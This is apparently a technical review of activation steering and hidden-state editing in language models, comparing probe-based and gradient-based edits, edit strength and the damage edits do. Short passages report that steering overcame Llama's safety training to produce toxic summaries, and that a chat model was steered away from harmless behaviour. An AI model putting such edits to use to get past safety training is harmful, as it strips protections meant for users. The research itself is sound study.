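The first, INLP, trains a linear probe and projects every hidden state onto the surface where w·h is zero. It then trains a new probe on the projected states and repeats. Apart from the constant b, each projection is a minimal edit, whichever side the hidden state starts on.

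The second, AlterRep, comes from Ravfogel and colleagues' study of relative clauses. It uses the same probes as INLP but places the hidden state on the wanted side of each surface, at α times its original distance, where the user chooses α. With α = 0.1, a hidden state one unit on the wrong side moves 1.1 units and ends 0.1 past the surface. One that starts four units away ends 0.4 past it. The overshoot therefore grows with the starting distance, whereas a target confidence adds the same overshoot to every edit. Hidden states already on the wanted side also end at α times their original distance, so any α below 1 pulls them back towards the surface.

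RLACE also removes the concept with a linear projection. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack follow the gradient of a nonlinear probe and change each number in the hidden state by at most ε. The table gives each method's scores in BERT's final layer, at the setting with the highest reliability.

| Method | Setting | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | α = 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.835 |
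| FGSM | ε = 0.112 | 0.892 | 0.399 | 0.552 |
| AutoAttack | ε = 0.112 | 0.843 | 0.369 | 0.514 |
| PGD | ε = 0.112 | 0.734 | 0.390 | 0.509 |
| INLP | 8 directions | 0.331 | 0.779 | 0.464 |
| RLACE | 33 directions | 0.296 | 0.778 | 0.429 |

For INLP and RLACE, which aim to remove the concept, completeness is 1 when the validation probe gives both values equal probability and 0 when it gives one value a probability of 1. INLP's score of 0.331 means that the validation probe still gave one value a probability of about 0.83 on average. INLP had moved the hidden state to the boundaries of eight probes, but not to the boundary of another probe for the same concept. Canby and colleagues suggest that this is because the subject of an English sentence is always singular or plural, so the validation probes weren't trained on anything like the projected states. This supports the earlier objection to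 stopping at the probe's boundary.

At α = 0.1, AlterRep moved hidden states past each surface by only a tenth of their original distance from it, yet this completely switched the validation probe's classifications. At most values of α, BERT's accuracy also fell by nearly the maximum possible, so nearly every answer flipped. Here a short step past the boundary was enough, and a larger one could change few additional answers.

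But the final layer is the most favourable place for such a result, because only BERT's prediction head comes after it. That leaves little computation that could respond differently from the probe. AlterRep also moved the hidden state along several directions at once rather than along a single w. Canby and colleagues measured BERT's accuracy only for final-layer edits, so we can't tell from their results whether a short step would have worked in the middle of the network.

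Stronger edits generally raised completeness and lowered selectivity, and beyond some strength reliability levelled off or fell. With the three gradient methods, BERT's accuracy dropped most at values of ε above the most reliable one, so choosing ε by reliability would have flipped fewer answers than a larger ε. The gradient methods were also the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, while AlterRep was the most reliable only in layers 10 to 12. This may be because the earlier layers represent grammatical number less linearly, a problem that moving further along a straight line wouldn't solve.

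### Using the model's own boundary

Khorasani and colleagues propose Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention (HDMI), a method that doesn't use a probe. It raises the *margin*, which is the model's logit for the wanted word minus its logit for the original one.

In a language model's final layer, each word's logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, plus a constant. The margin between "lock" and "locks" is the difference between their logits, so it has the same form, with weights equal to those for "lock" minus those for "locks". The model's own boundary between the two words is therefore flat, like a linear probe's, and the vector of weight differences is perpendicular to it. The researchers prove that, for a given length, a push along this vector raises the margin most. They also show that a push of the same length along the wanted word's weights alone raises it only cos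 θ times as much, where θ is the angle between the two directions.

The second push can even have the opposite effect. If the original word's weights are twice the wanted word's, pushing towards the wanted word raises the original word's logit twice as fast as the wanted word's. In a test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ignoring the original word lowered completeness from 0.941 to 0.741 and left selectivity almost unchanged.

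Khorasani and colleagues reran the comparison on the same kind of Wikipedia sentences, using Llama and the much smaller Pythia-70M.

| Model and method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HDMI | 0.941 | 0.812 | 0.872 |
| Llama, AlterRep | 0.949 | 0.654 | 0.774 |
| Llama, PGD | 0.540 | 0.415 | 0.469 |
| Llama, FGSM | 0.581 | 0.334 | 0.424 |
| Pythia, HDMI | 0.934 | 0.854 | 0.892 |
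| Pythia, FGSM | 0.439 | 0.996 | 0.610 |
| Pythia, AlterRep | 0.995 | 0.323 | 0.488 |

The paper's two tables give different reliabilities for PGD in Pythia, 0.609 and 0.469. HDMI and AlterRep changed the subject's number about equally well in Llama, but HDMI disturbed the nearby noun less. The gap was wider in Pythia. HDMI was less reliable than AlterRep and FGSM on one Llama task, which used sentences where a word such as "what" stands for something missing later in the sentence. Its reliability there was 0.635, compared with 0.684 for AlterRep and 0.958 for FGSM.

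Part of HDMI's advantage may come from poor editing probes. On some of the other grammatical tasks in Pythia, these probes were only about 70% accurate. AlterRep's completeness on several Pythia tasks was exactly 0.5, which is what an edit would score if it produced the wanted value half the time.

The comparison changes the edit's length as well as its direction. HDMI takes 30 steps, each equal to the gradient of the margin. By the paper's formula, this gradient is the same at every step in the final layer, so for a given pair of words the edit always adds 30 times the difference between their weights. HDMI doesn't stop when the answer flips, even though the model's own boundary between the two words is flat there and the smallest edit that crosses it could be calculated exactly.

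Khorasani and colleagues scored the edits only with validation probes and didn't count changes in the model's output. A count would have been of little use in the final layer, where a long enough push along the weight difference will always raise the wanted word's score above the other's. For the same reason, HDMI is more useful for changing a model's answer than for linguistic research. Pushing the model from "locks" to "lock" can't show that it normally uses the subject's number to choose between them.

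### Small edits that have almost no effect

In earlier layers, the model's boundary isn't flat, and its output may hardly respond to a small edit. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated hidden states near the start of GPT-2 small in random directions without changing their length. The model's predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. They call this range an *activation plateau*. Randomly generated hidden states had no such plateau.

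A turn of 40 degrees moves a hidden state by 68% of its length. The fixed-scale shifts that worked best in Llama were smaller, about a quarter to a half of the typical length. The models and layers differ, but the comparison suggests that a useful direction takes the hidden state off the plateau over a shorter distance than a random one does.

Two examples from Gemma-2-9B support the same conclusion. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) prompted the model with "The other day I met someone who". When they rotated the hidden state 30 degrees towards poverty, the model generated text about a man with no money for food. When they rotated it 20 degrees towards femininity, the text described someone wearing earrings. These rotations move the hidden state by 52% and 35% of its length.

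They then compared directions systematically in six models, rotating hidden states in an early layer and measuring the change in the second-to-last layer. By one measure, the most responsive directions were about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive. The researchers first tried a single threshold for leaving the plateau, but dropped it because the least responsive directions never reached it at any angle, which means the size of an edit in those directions hardly matters.

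Their main finding concerns mixtures of two directions, which is relevant here because a probe's direction often mixes the intended concept with others. Let x and y be the two parts of a mixed push, each divided by the push needed to leave the plateau along that direction alone. The mixture leaves the plateau when

x^p + y^p = 1

If p is 2, the model doesn't distinguish the two directions from mixtures of them. The researchers found roughly this for random directions. For difference-of-means directions such as gender and wealth, the median p was 2.3, so the hidden state has to move further along a mixture. If both directions are equally sensitive, it must move 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far along an even mixture, which is about 5% further when p is 2.3. This is far too little to explain why some probe directions have no effect on the model.

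The effect of an edit also depends on the layer where it is made. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last token and gradually moved GPT-2 Large's hidden state from one prompt's to the other's. For some pairs, the output stayed close to the first prompt's for much of the way (a plateau) and then switched abruptly to the second's. For others, it changed steadily. The plateaus were flatter and the switch was sharper when there were more layers between the edit and the output. The plateaus disappeared when the researchers held constant the output of the MLP blocks, which process each token separately, but largely survived when they held the attention output constant.

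Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) report in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* that untrained networks have no stable regions, and that the boundaries between regions are sharper in larger models and sharpen with training. A path between two prompts typically crosses only one of these boundaries. If the model's answer depends on crossing it, an edit that stops at the probe's boundary may end on either side of the region boundary.

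This could explain why a short step was enough in BERT's final layer, where there were no later layers whose MLP blocks could flatten the response. In an early layer, the same step might leave the hidden state on its original plateau, and a longer step would then be better. The evidence is indirect because these experiments moved hidden states along random directions, concept directions or whole differences between prompts, and did not use a probe to set the size of the edit. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also mention that later layers may cause plateaus by correcting small departures from the kinds of hidden state that real inputs produce. If so, the effect of an edit would depend on how unusual the edited state is as well as on how far it moved.

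### Inputs that move the wrong way

For some inputs, the edit makes the wanted answer less likely. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested difference-of-means vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each test question had two possible answers, only one of which showed the behaviour. Braun measured the model's logit for that answer minus its logit for the other. Adding the vector at layer 13 with a multiplier of 1 lowered this difference for about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. The difference can fall without changing the model's answer, so these figures don't show how often the answer changed.

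A linear probe would not have revealed the problem. Braun trained one to separate hidden states for the two answers, then added the steering vector to the states for the unwanted answer. The shifted states lined up with those for the wanted answer along the probe's direction, even for a behaviour that was hard to steer. Much of this follows from arithmetic. At a multiplier of 1, a difference-of-means vector moves the average of one group exactly onto the average of the other, so the two groups' average logits match for every linear probe, however the model responds.

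Good separation by the probe doesn't show that steering will work either. Braun found that the probe separated the two groups with little overlap even for a behaviour that was hard to steer. But the probe had only 1,000 hidden states to separate, fewer than the 4,096 numbers in each state, so near-perfect separation is unsurprising.

The position of the edit does not seem to explain the unreliability. Braun's main vectors came from hidden states at the answer token, one token after the model chooses its answer, but vectors made from the end of the prompt, before any answer, were no more reliable. Across seven ways of building the vector, between 29% and 43% of the questions moved the wrong way.

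The direction is a more likely cause. Each vector is an average of 250 differences between pairs of hidden states, and fewer questions moved the wrong way when these differences pointed in similar directions. Relative to the average length for each behaviour, the differences varied in length about as much for easy behaviours as for hard ones, and Braun concludes that variation in length was "not the main culprit". This is some evidence that the problem doesn't come from using one edit size for every input, but it isn't conclusive, because the distance between two training examples isn't the same as the distance a new question's hidden state has to move.

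In the earlier formula, cos θ is probably positive for most questions and negative for the rest. A longer push would then make the answers to the second group worse, at least until the hidden state had moved far enough for the later layers to respond differently. A shorter push would do less harm but wouldn't produce the wanted answer, though a push in another direction might. When vectors were built in different ways, largely the same behaviours were hard to steer, but the individual questions on which steering worked often differed, and in some cases one vector tended to work where another failed.

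## How benefit and damage grow with the size of the edit

Lengthening an edit can make it stronger, but each further increase may add less benefit and do more harm than the last. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) work out how both effects change with the multiplier on a difference-of-means vector. They prove their results for a very simple language model and then check them on real ones.

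### The simplified model

Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume that each token in the model's vocabulary belongs to exactly one concept, that all concepts contain the same number of tokens, and that all the tokens in a prompt come from the same concept. A token has one probability after any prompt from its own concept and a lower one after any other prompt. The hidden state for each prompt is a free set of numbers rather than the output of earlier layers, and a single linear step turns it into a logit for every token. They also assume that training has fitted the probabilities perfectly.

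They then add s times the difference-of-means vector to the hidden state. If p(z) is the probability of token z before the edit, its probability afterwards is

p(z) · e^(s·M(z)) / (the sum of the same product over all tokens)

M(z) is the token's average log-probability after prompts with the target concept, minus its average log-probability after prompts without it. M is positive for every token in the target concept and zero or negative for every other token.

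As s grows, the probability of a token z changes at a rate equal to that probability times the difference between M(z) and the average M, where the average weights each token by its current probability. A token therefore becomes more likely as long as its M is above average. But the edit moves probability towards tokens with a high M, which raises the average. For almost every token, the average eventually exceeds its M, after which its probability falls.

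Off-target tokens reach their peak probability at a smaller multiplier s than target tokens do, because the average M rises with s and passes their lower M first. Some peak at a negative s, so any positive push makes them less likely. Tokens with the highest M keep becoming more likely as s grows, because the average never passes their M, while tokens with the lowest M always become less likely.

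### An example with four words

Suppose a prompt ends in "I feel", and only four words can follow. After gloomy prompts, the probabilities are 0.60 for "sad", 0.30 for "tired", 0.09 for "glad" and 0.01 for "ecstatic". After joyful prompts, they are 0.05, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.20. These invented numbers satisfy all the assumptions, with "sad" and "tired" as one concept and "glad" and "ecstatic" as the other. The table shows what happens to a gloomy prompt as the push towards joy grows. The last column shows the rise in *cross-entropy*, which is the average of −log(p) over next words drawn from the original gloomy probabilities, where p is the probability the model gives to each word.

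| Multiplier | "sad" | "tired" | "glad" | "ecstatic" | Both joyful words | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.246 | 0.389 | 0.301 | 0.064 | 0.365 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.700 | 1.36 |
| 1.5 | 0.006 | 0.099 | 0.509 | 0.386 | 0.895 | 2.88 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.030 | 0.397 | 0.572 | 0.970 | 4.67 |
| 3 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.161 | 0.837 | 0.998 | 8.64 |

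"Tired" is off-target, but it becomes more likely at first because "sad" loses so much probability. Its probability peaks at a multiplier of 0.43. The probability of "glad" peaks at 1.26, then falls as "ecstatic" becomes more likely. At a multiplier of 1, the gloomy prompt produces the same probabilities as a joyful one. A larger multiplier exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of prompt, and at 3 the model would write "ecstatic" five times out of six.

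The combined probability of the joyful words follows an S-shaped curve. The first half unit of push adds 0.265, the second 0.335, the third 0.195 and the fourth 0.074. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the target concept always becomes more likely as the multiplier grows. The log-odds of the concept rise at a rate equal to the average M inside it minus the average M outside it. If that gap stayed constant, the curve would be exactly logistic. For a concept that contains neither the highest nor the lowest M, the paper's formula gives a probability of zero after a very long push in either direction, although its commentary describes a return to the original probability.

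### The cost in cross-entropy

For a small multiplier s, cross-entropy rises by approximately s²/2 times the variance of M, where the variance is taken over possible next tokens and averaged across prompts. The unedited model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy on this data, so the curve is flat at s = 0 and the rise has no term proportional to s. In the example, a multiplier of 0.1 raises cross-entropy by 0.012, and 0.2 raises it by 0.048, about four times as much.

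Cross-entropy rises with the intended effect of steering as well as with unintended damage. In the example, it has risen by 1.36 at a multiplier of 1, even though the model's probabilities are exactly right for joyful text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades the model's overall performance. That is true of cross-entropy, but the increase includes the change that steering was meant to produce.

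In the simplified model, cross-entropy keeps rising as the push grows, but in a real transformer it levels off because the transformer rescales the hidden state to a standard length before computing the logits. The edit carries through to the last layer, while the later layers' own contributions stay bounded because those layers also rescale their inputs. A long enough push therefore outweighs everything else in the hidden state, and only the push's direction remains after rescaling. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits then approach fixed values that depend on the steering vector but not on the prompt, so the next-token probabilities become the same whatever the user wrote.

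### Checks on eleven models

The experiments covered 11 models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, and 12 concepts such as joy, evil and lying. For each concept, Taimeskhanov and colleagues built the vector from 500 passages that expressed it and 500 that did not.

The tokens checked for a rise and fall were chosen from the most likely ones at a multiplier of 200. For edits in the middle and late layers, these were mostly words connected with the concept, such as "happiness" and "laughter" for joy. Most of them rose and then fell, while a few kept rising. Because nearly all were target words, the plots are little help in judging whether off-target words peak earlier. The tokens that eventually dominated generally had the most extreme M only when the edit was in the last layer, as expected from the simplified model, which has no layers after the edit.

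The S-shaped curve was less reliable when the researchers sampled 32 continuations of each prompt at each strength and asked Gemma 3 12B to judge whether the concept was present. The curves were S-shaped more often than not, but edits in early layers and harder concepts such as lying gave erratic results. In Gemma 3 1B, the curve for evil rose early, dipped and rose again, partly because the judge counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter prompt for the judge removed much of the early rise. With the original prompt, the judge accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a nonsensical sentence, so a high score was no evidence of usable text.

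As predicted, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text rose in every model as the push grew in either direction from zero, then levelled off for very large pushes. MMLU scores fell as the multiplier grew.

Based on these results, Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the multiplier in two steps. The first is to find the largest multiplier at which the model still works, before its probability collapses onto a few tokens or its output stops depending on the prompt. The second is to search below that limit for the multiplier that makes the concept most likely without exceeding a cap on damage, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy. This would narrow the tuning searches described earlier. In their theory, however, concept probability and cross-entropy both rise with the multiplier, so the second step always gives the largest multiplier the cap allows. In the example, a cap of 0.33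 gives a multiplier of 0.5, and a cap of 1.36 gives a multiplier of 1. The theory does not determine how large the cap should be.

### Linear gain and quadratic loss

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* that, for small edits, alignment rises linearly with the length of the added vector and helpfulness falls quadratically. They add a vector of the same length to each layer they edit. They measure alignment as the probability of an acceptable response minus the probability of an unacceptable one, a score from −1 to 1, and helpfulness as the probability of the correct answer to an unrelated question.

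If an edit of size t brought a gain of a·t and a loss of c·t², increasing t slightly would add a to the gain and 2ct to the loss per unit of increase. The best size would be a/(2c), where these two rates are equal, and at twice that size the loss would cancel the whole gain. A small enough edit would always be worthwhile, because the loss is almost zero when t is small and grows more slowly than the gain at first.

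What Wolf and colleagues prove is weaker than this. Their first theorem assumes that the edits combine to change the final hidden state in a direction that separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. If the alignment score starts at B, then after a push of length r it is at least

tanh(K·r + arctanh B)

where K depends on how cleanly the change separates the two kinds of response. Near zero, this bound rises by K(1 − B²) per unit of push. That is 0.75K for a model that starts at −0.5, but only 0.02K for one that starts at −0.99. A model that almost never gives an acceptable response may therefore need a substantial push before the linear stretch begins.

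The paper's second theorem gives an upper limit on helpfulness, assuming that on unrelated questions the edit acts like random noise on the logits of the likely answers. The limit is parabolic near zero and shrinks in proportion to 1/r² when the edit's length, r, is very large. An upper limit can show that long edits must do damage, but not that short ones do little. This one also starts above the model's actual helpfulness. With values in the range the paper reports, it doesn't fall below the original level until r is about 3.1, so for any shorter edit it is compatible with either no loss or a large one.

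The cross-entropy theorem is a better reason to expect the loss to grow quadratically with the size of the push, but it assumes that the unedited model already has the best possible score on the chosen measure. If it doesn't, a small push can raise or lower the score linearly. Li and colleagues' truthfulness edit, for example, raised accuracy on MMLU.

Wolf and colleagues' measurements support the rule of thumb better than their theorems do. They steered Llama 2 13B towards harmless and non-racist behaviour, and steered its chat version the opposite way. At an edit length of 2.5, the score for the target behaviour went from negative to positive in all four cases, while accuracy on MMLU did not fall much. Both curves had roughly the predicted shapes. However, fitting the alignment curves gave values of K from 0.5 to 3, while direct estimates from the hidden states gave 0.1 to 0.4. Faster growth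 is consistent with a lower bound, but this gap means that the direct estimates can't be used to set the edit size in advance.

To see where the approximation stops holding, suppose both bounds were exact. Let K be 1, with an initial alignment score of −0.5, a model accuracy of 80%, and a damage rate in the middle of the fitted range.

| Length of push | Gain in alignment | Linear estimate | Loss of helpfulness | Quadratic estimate |
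|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 0.073 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 1.49 | 2.25 | 0.147 | 0.180 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 4.50 | 0.379 | 0.720 |

The linear estimate is reasonable up to a length of about 2 and useless soon afterwards, because the score can't rise above 1. If a point of alignment and a point of helpfulness count equally, the rule a/(2c) gives a best length of 18.75, far outside the range where either estimate holds, while the full curves give 2.5. The best length here depends mostly on where the gain stops growing. If helpfulness counts ten times as much, the rule gives 1.9 and the full curves give 1.4, so the approximation is more useful when damage is weighted heavily.

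### Preference and utility

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures gain and damage on the same scale. For each question, the researchers wrote two matching answers, one expressing the concept and one expressing its opposite, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. They measure gain by the *preference log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. To measure whether the model can still do the task, they use the *utility log-odds*, ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the sum of the two probabilities.

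Xu and colleagues varied the multiplier on an added vector in Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using questions about psychopathy, power-seeking and ten concepts from *AxBench*. Preference typically rose linearly for small multipliers, then levelled off. Utility was highest near a multiplier of zero, stayed close to its maximum over a narrow range, then declined and levelled off. The curves had much the same shapes when they changed the model's weights instead of adding a vector.

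Their explanation is the main argument for the minimal edit, that later layers process unfamiliar hidden states less reliably. The researchers represent this with a factor V(m), which is close to 1 near the states that real inputs produce and falls towards zero as the multiplier m carries the hidden state away from them. They fit the two curves with

preference = (a·m + c)·V(m) + b

utility = c'·V'(m) + b'

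where the letters other than m and V stand for fitted constants. Preference has a term that grows with the push, while utility can only decline as V' falls. If V falls faster than 1/m, preference itself eventually returns towards b, and pushing harder undoes the gain.

The formulas fit well, usually explaining over 95% of the variation in preference and over 97% in utility. But each has at least eight adjustable constants, including separate decay rates for positive and negative pushes, so it could fit many smooth curves. The fits also don't measure how far the edited states are from familiar ones. Preference and utility have separate versions of V, so a good fit to both doesn't show that they share a single cause.

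A harder test is to fit the curves on one set of questions and use them to predict the results on another. For difference-of-means vectors, predictions for utility explained 97% or more of the variation in five of six cases and 37% in the sixth. Predictions for preference ranged from explaining 99% of the variation to doing worse than predicting the average. This suggests that an edit's damage on new inputs may be easier to predict than its benefit.

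Utility sometimes rose slightly for small pushes in one direction or the other, as expected if the unedited model isn't quite the best by this measure. The measure is also narrow, since a model could write a good review that resembled neither of the two prepared answers and its utility would still fall.

### What happens to the text

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, evaluated complete summaries of chat messages, news stories and scientific papers from thirteen Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using difference-of-means vectors with multipliers from −5 to 5. The average sentiment of Llama 1B's news summaries rose from −0.08 without an edit to 0.20 at a multiplier of 1 and 0.79 at 2. The second unit therefore raised sentiment about twice as much as the first, as it would on the lower part of an S-shaped curve. Someone who stopped at a multiplier of 1 because the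 gain was small would have missed most of the effect.

Quality fell substantially in all the models once the multiplier went beyond 2 in either direction. The models first added false information that suited the edit. A model steered towards positive sentiment might add good news that was not in the article. This happened more with sentiment than with readability, which can change while the facts stay the same. At larger multipliers, the models repeated words associated with the steering direction. Llama 8B's topic scores rose up to a multiplier of 2 but were lower at 5, because the text was too degraded to stay on topic. Larger models lost less quality at the same multiplier.

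An edit can damage the text before it has the intended effect, as happened with toxicity. In Llama 8B, the quality of the summaries dropped markedly above a multiplier of 1, but toxic text appeared only at 2 or more. Braun and colleagues think the model's safety training suppressed toxic text until the edit was large enough to take the hidden state outside its normal range. Adding a prompt that asked for toxic text made moderate multipliers effective. In Gemma 12B, prompts also reduced the multiplier needed for a similar change in sentiment from about 1.5 to 0.5.

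The useful range of strengths can be very narrow. *Steerable by Design* (2026) steered a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B along a difference-of-means direction. A judge gave the text one score for the concept and a combined score for fluency and following the instruction. When the strength increased from 0.2 to 0.4, the concept score rose from 0.50 to 0.82, but the combined score fell from 1.01 to 0.25. By a strength of 4, the combined score was 0.04, yet the concept score was still rising because the judge could recognise the concept in incoherent text.

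The effect of an edit's size also depends on the layer. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) measured how well edits make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. In early layers, a multiplier of 1 was enough, and strong edits severely damaged coherence. Later layers needed stronger edits, with a multiplier of 5 working best around layer 20, but text quality there stayed stable even at high strengths. Hidden states usually have larger norms in late layers, which may explain part of the difference.

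### What perplexity misses

Many researchers would measure this damage with perplexity, which has already proved unreliable for repetitive text. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested perplexity systematically in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*. They used prompting, fine-tuning and three kinds of hidden-state edit to make four models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, write about 60 concepts such as carrots and golf. A large language model graded the texts for fluency, and its grades agreed reasonably well with human ratings on a sample of about 1,200.

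In the base models, the edits that introduced the concept most successfully also greatly reduced fluency and prompt-following. The edits did little harm to the instruction-tuned models but barely introduced the concept. The study compares methods, not edit sizes, so it doesn't show whether stronger edits would have worked on the tuned models or how much harm they would have done.

Across all combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and graded fluency was zero. In one of the paper's examples, a passage that kept repeating "carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of 4.29, lower than any normal sentence in the comparison. The well-formed question "What is the sound of the carrot?" scored 50.31, because it is short and the word "carrot" is unexpected there. Choosing the edit size with the lowest perplexity could therefore mean choosing one that makes the model repeat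 itself.

A much simpler measure, the *type-token ratio*, did better, and its rank correlation with fluency was 0.81. This ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. It worked because the edits mostly ruined the text by making it repetitive. Macocco and colleagues doubt that it would be as useful for methods that do subtler damage.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured the edited model's cross-entropy on ordinary human text, whereas the usual perplexity check uses another model to score text the edited model wrote. The two measures are mathematically close, but an edited model can't improve its score on human text by repeating itself. However, cross-entropy still rises when the edit does only what the user wanted, and it doesn't show which mistakes the model will make in its own writing.

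Perplexity and the type-token ratio don't detect damage that leaves the text fluent and varied. For example, an answer can drift off the subject. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), relevance to the user's question averaged 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two kinds of prompting. The model can also write much the same thing every time, which can't be detected from a single text. Macocco and colleagues found that the continuations became more alike as the concept came through more strongly, and suggest that this was only partly because they shared a subject. The false statements in the summaries are even harder to detect, because they read like any other sentence until someone checks them against the article.

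## Whether the shortest edit is the least harmful one

So far, we have measured the size of an edit by its Euclidean length. Using that length to measure harm assumes that a unit of change is equally harmful in every direction, which is unlikely to be true of a network. Hidden states vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, and the later layers respond more to changes in some directions than in others. Under a different measure of harm, the least harmful edit that reaches the boundary has a different direction and a greater Euclidean length.

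### The cheapest edit under any measure

Let a symmetric matrix M set the price of changes, so that an edit d costs d·Md. If M is the identity matrix, this is the squared length. The edit has to raise the probe logit by c, where c is −g for the minimal edit and logit(p*) − g for a target confidence. The method used for the minimal edit again gives the answer. Setting the derivative of

d·Md + λ(w·d − c)

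to zero gives 2Md + λw = 0, so d must be a multiple of M⁻¹w. The constraint fixes the multiple:

d = c · M⁻¹w / (w·M⁻¹w)

With the identity matrix, this is c·w/|w|², the Euclidean edit.

A common alternative uses the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number in the hidden state varies and how the numbers vary together. Setting M to Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to movement along directions in which real hidden states differ widely. The shortest edit then runs along Σw, and its squared length under M is c²/(w·Σw). Since w·Σw is the variance of the probe logit, the edit's length under M is the rise in the logit, measured in standard deviations.

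In a new two-number example, the first number has variance 4, the second has variance 1, and they are uncorrelated, so Σ = diag(4, 1). Let w = (0.5, 1) and c = 1. The Euclidean edit is (0.4, 0.8), with length 0.89 and a squared covariance-scaled length of 0.4²/4 + 0.8² = 0.68. The edit along Σw is (1, 0.5), with length 1.12 and a squared scaled length of 0.50. The longer edit is more typical because it puts most of the change into the number that varies more.

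If the hidden states with and without the concept are normally distributed with the same covariance Σ, the best linear probe has w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the two group averages. Then Σw is the difference-of-means vector, μ₁ − μ₀, which is (2, 1) in the example. Adding this vector moves μ₀ to μ₁ and raises the logit by 2. Starting from μ₀, the Euclidean edit with the same effect on the logit misses μ₁ by (1.2, −0.6). This may help explain why the difference-of-means direction worked better than the probe's direction in Li and colleagues' truthfulness experiment.

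The assumption that both groups have the same covariance is an idealisation. *MANCE* (2026), a method for erasing concepts, removes two extra directions because the groups' covariances can still differ after their means match. A probe fitted by least squares doesn't need the assumption, since multiplying its w by the covariance of all the hidden states together always gives a multiple of the difference of means. For a logistic probe with a ridge penalty, the product can point in a different direction.

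The scaled length also measures how unusual the change is, rather than how unusual the edited state is. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) instead uses a covariance-scaled distance to limit where the edited state can end up.

### The opposite weighting

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, penalize movement along high-variance directions more, rather than less. They define damage as the average squared change along all feature directions except the intended one. They argue that features that are often or strongly active in ordinary text should count for more, so they set M to the average of hhᵀ over such text. This matrix equals Σ when the hidden states average zero.

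The table compares the three choices in the example. Every edit raises the probe logit by 1.

| M | Edit | Length | Cost under Σ⁻¹ | Cost under Σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | (0.40, 0.80) | 0.89 | 0.68 | 1.28 |
| Σ⁻¹ | (1.00, 0.50) | 1.12 | 0.50 | 4.25 |
| Σ | (0.12, 0.94) | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The edit that is least harmful when weighted by Σ⁻¹ is by far the most harmful when weighted by Σ. Weighting by Σ⁻¹ assumes that later layers still work well after changes of a kind common in their inputs, while weighting by Σ assumes that the directions with the most variation hold the information most important to the model.

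In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, accuracy on six benchmarks fell as Nguyen and colleagues' measure of damage rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9. Almost any measure that grows with the size of the edit would probably correlate with accuracy similarly, so the result doesn't show that their weighting is better than the Euclidean one. It is more useful to compare methods at the same rate of successful steering, where their edit, which keeps the hidden state's length fixed, gave up to 20% higher accuracy than ActAdd. Their edit also steered more successfully than a rotation that treats all directions alike.

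### Measuring the cost in the model's output

Neither covariance matrix reflects how the network uses the edited state. That effect is easy to measure in the last layer, because a single step turns the hidden state into next-token probabilities. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) measure the harm there by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities before and after the edit.

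For a small edit d, this divergence is about half of d·Cd, where C is the covariance matrix of the tokens' weight vectors, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. C takes the place of M, so the small step that adds the least divergence for a given movement toward the boundary is in the direction C⁻¹w. Because C changes with the probabilities, the full edit is a curved path of many small steps. Park and colleagues call this *dual steering* because the path is straight in a second set of coordinates, the probability-weighted average of the token vectors.

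Their example of the problem with Euclidean steering is the prompt "He is my". An edit from male to female should move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave "friend" alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three words start at 0.89, 0.01 and 0.10. The edit lowers the logit of "father" and raises that of "mother" by equal amounts, without changing the logit of "friend". When "father" and "mother" are equally likely, "friend" has risen to 0.35, because "father" has lost far more probability than "mother" has gained. When "mother" has 95% of the combined probability of "father" and "mother", "friend" is at 0.19, and at 99.99% it falls to 0.01.

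The leak in this example is greatest at the boundary, where the minimal edit stops. Dual steering keeps the probability of "friend" at 0.10 throughout by also lowering its logit, which adds a sideways component and makes the edit longer.

Park and colleagues prove that, among all hidden states with a given probe logit, dual steering reaches the one whose output probabilities have the smallest KL divergence from the original ones, provided such a state exists. To prove that it also best preserves everything except the concept, they need two more assumptions:

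- The probe's logit must determine the probability of the concept at every hidden state, including edited ones.
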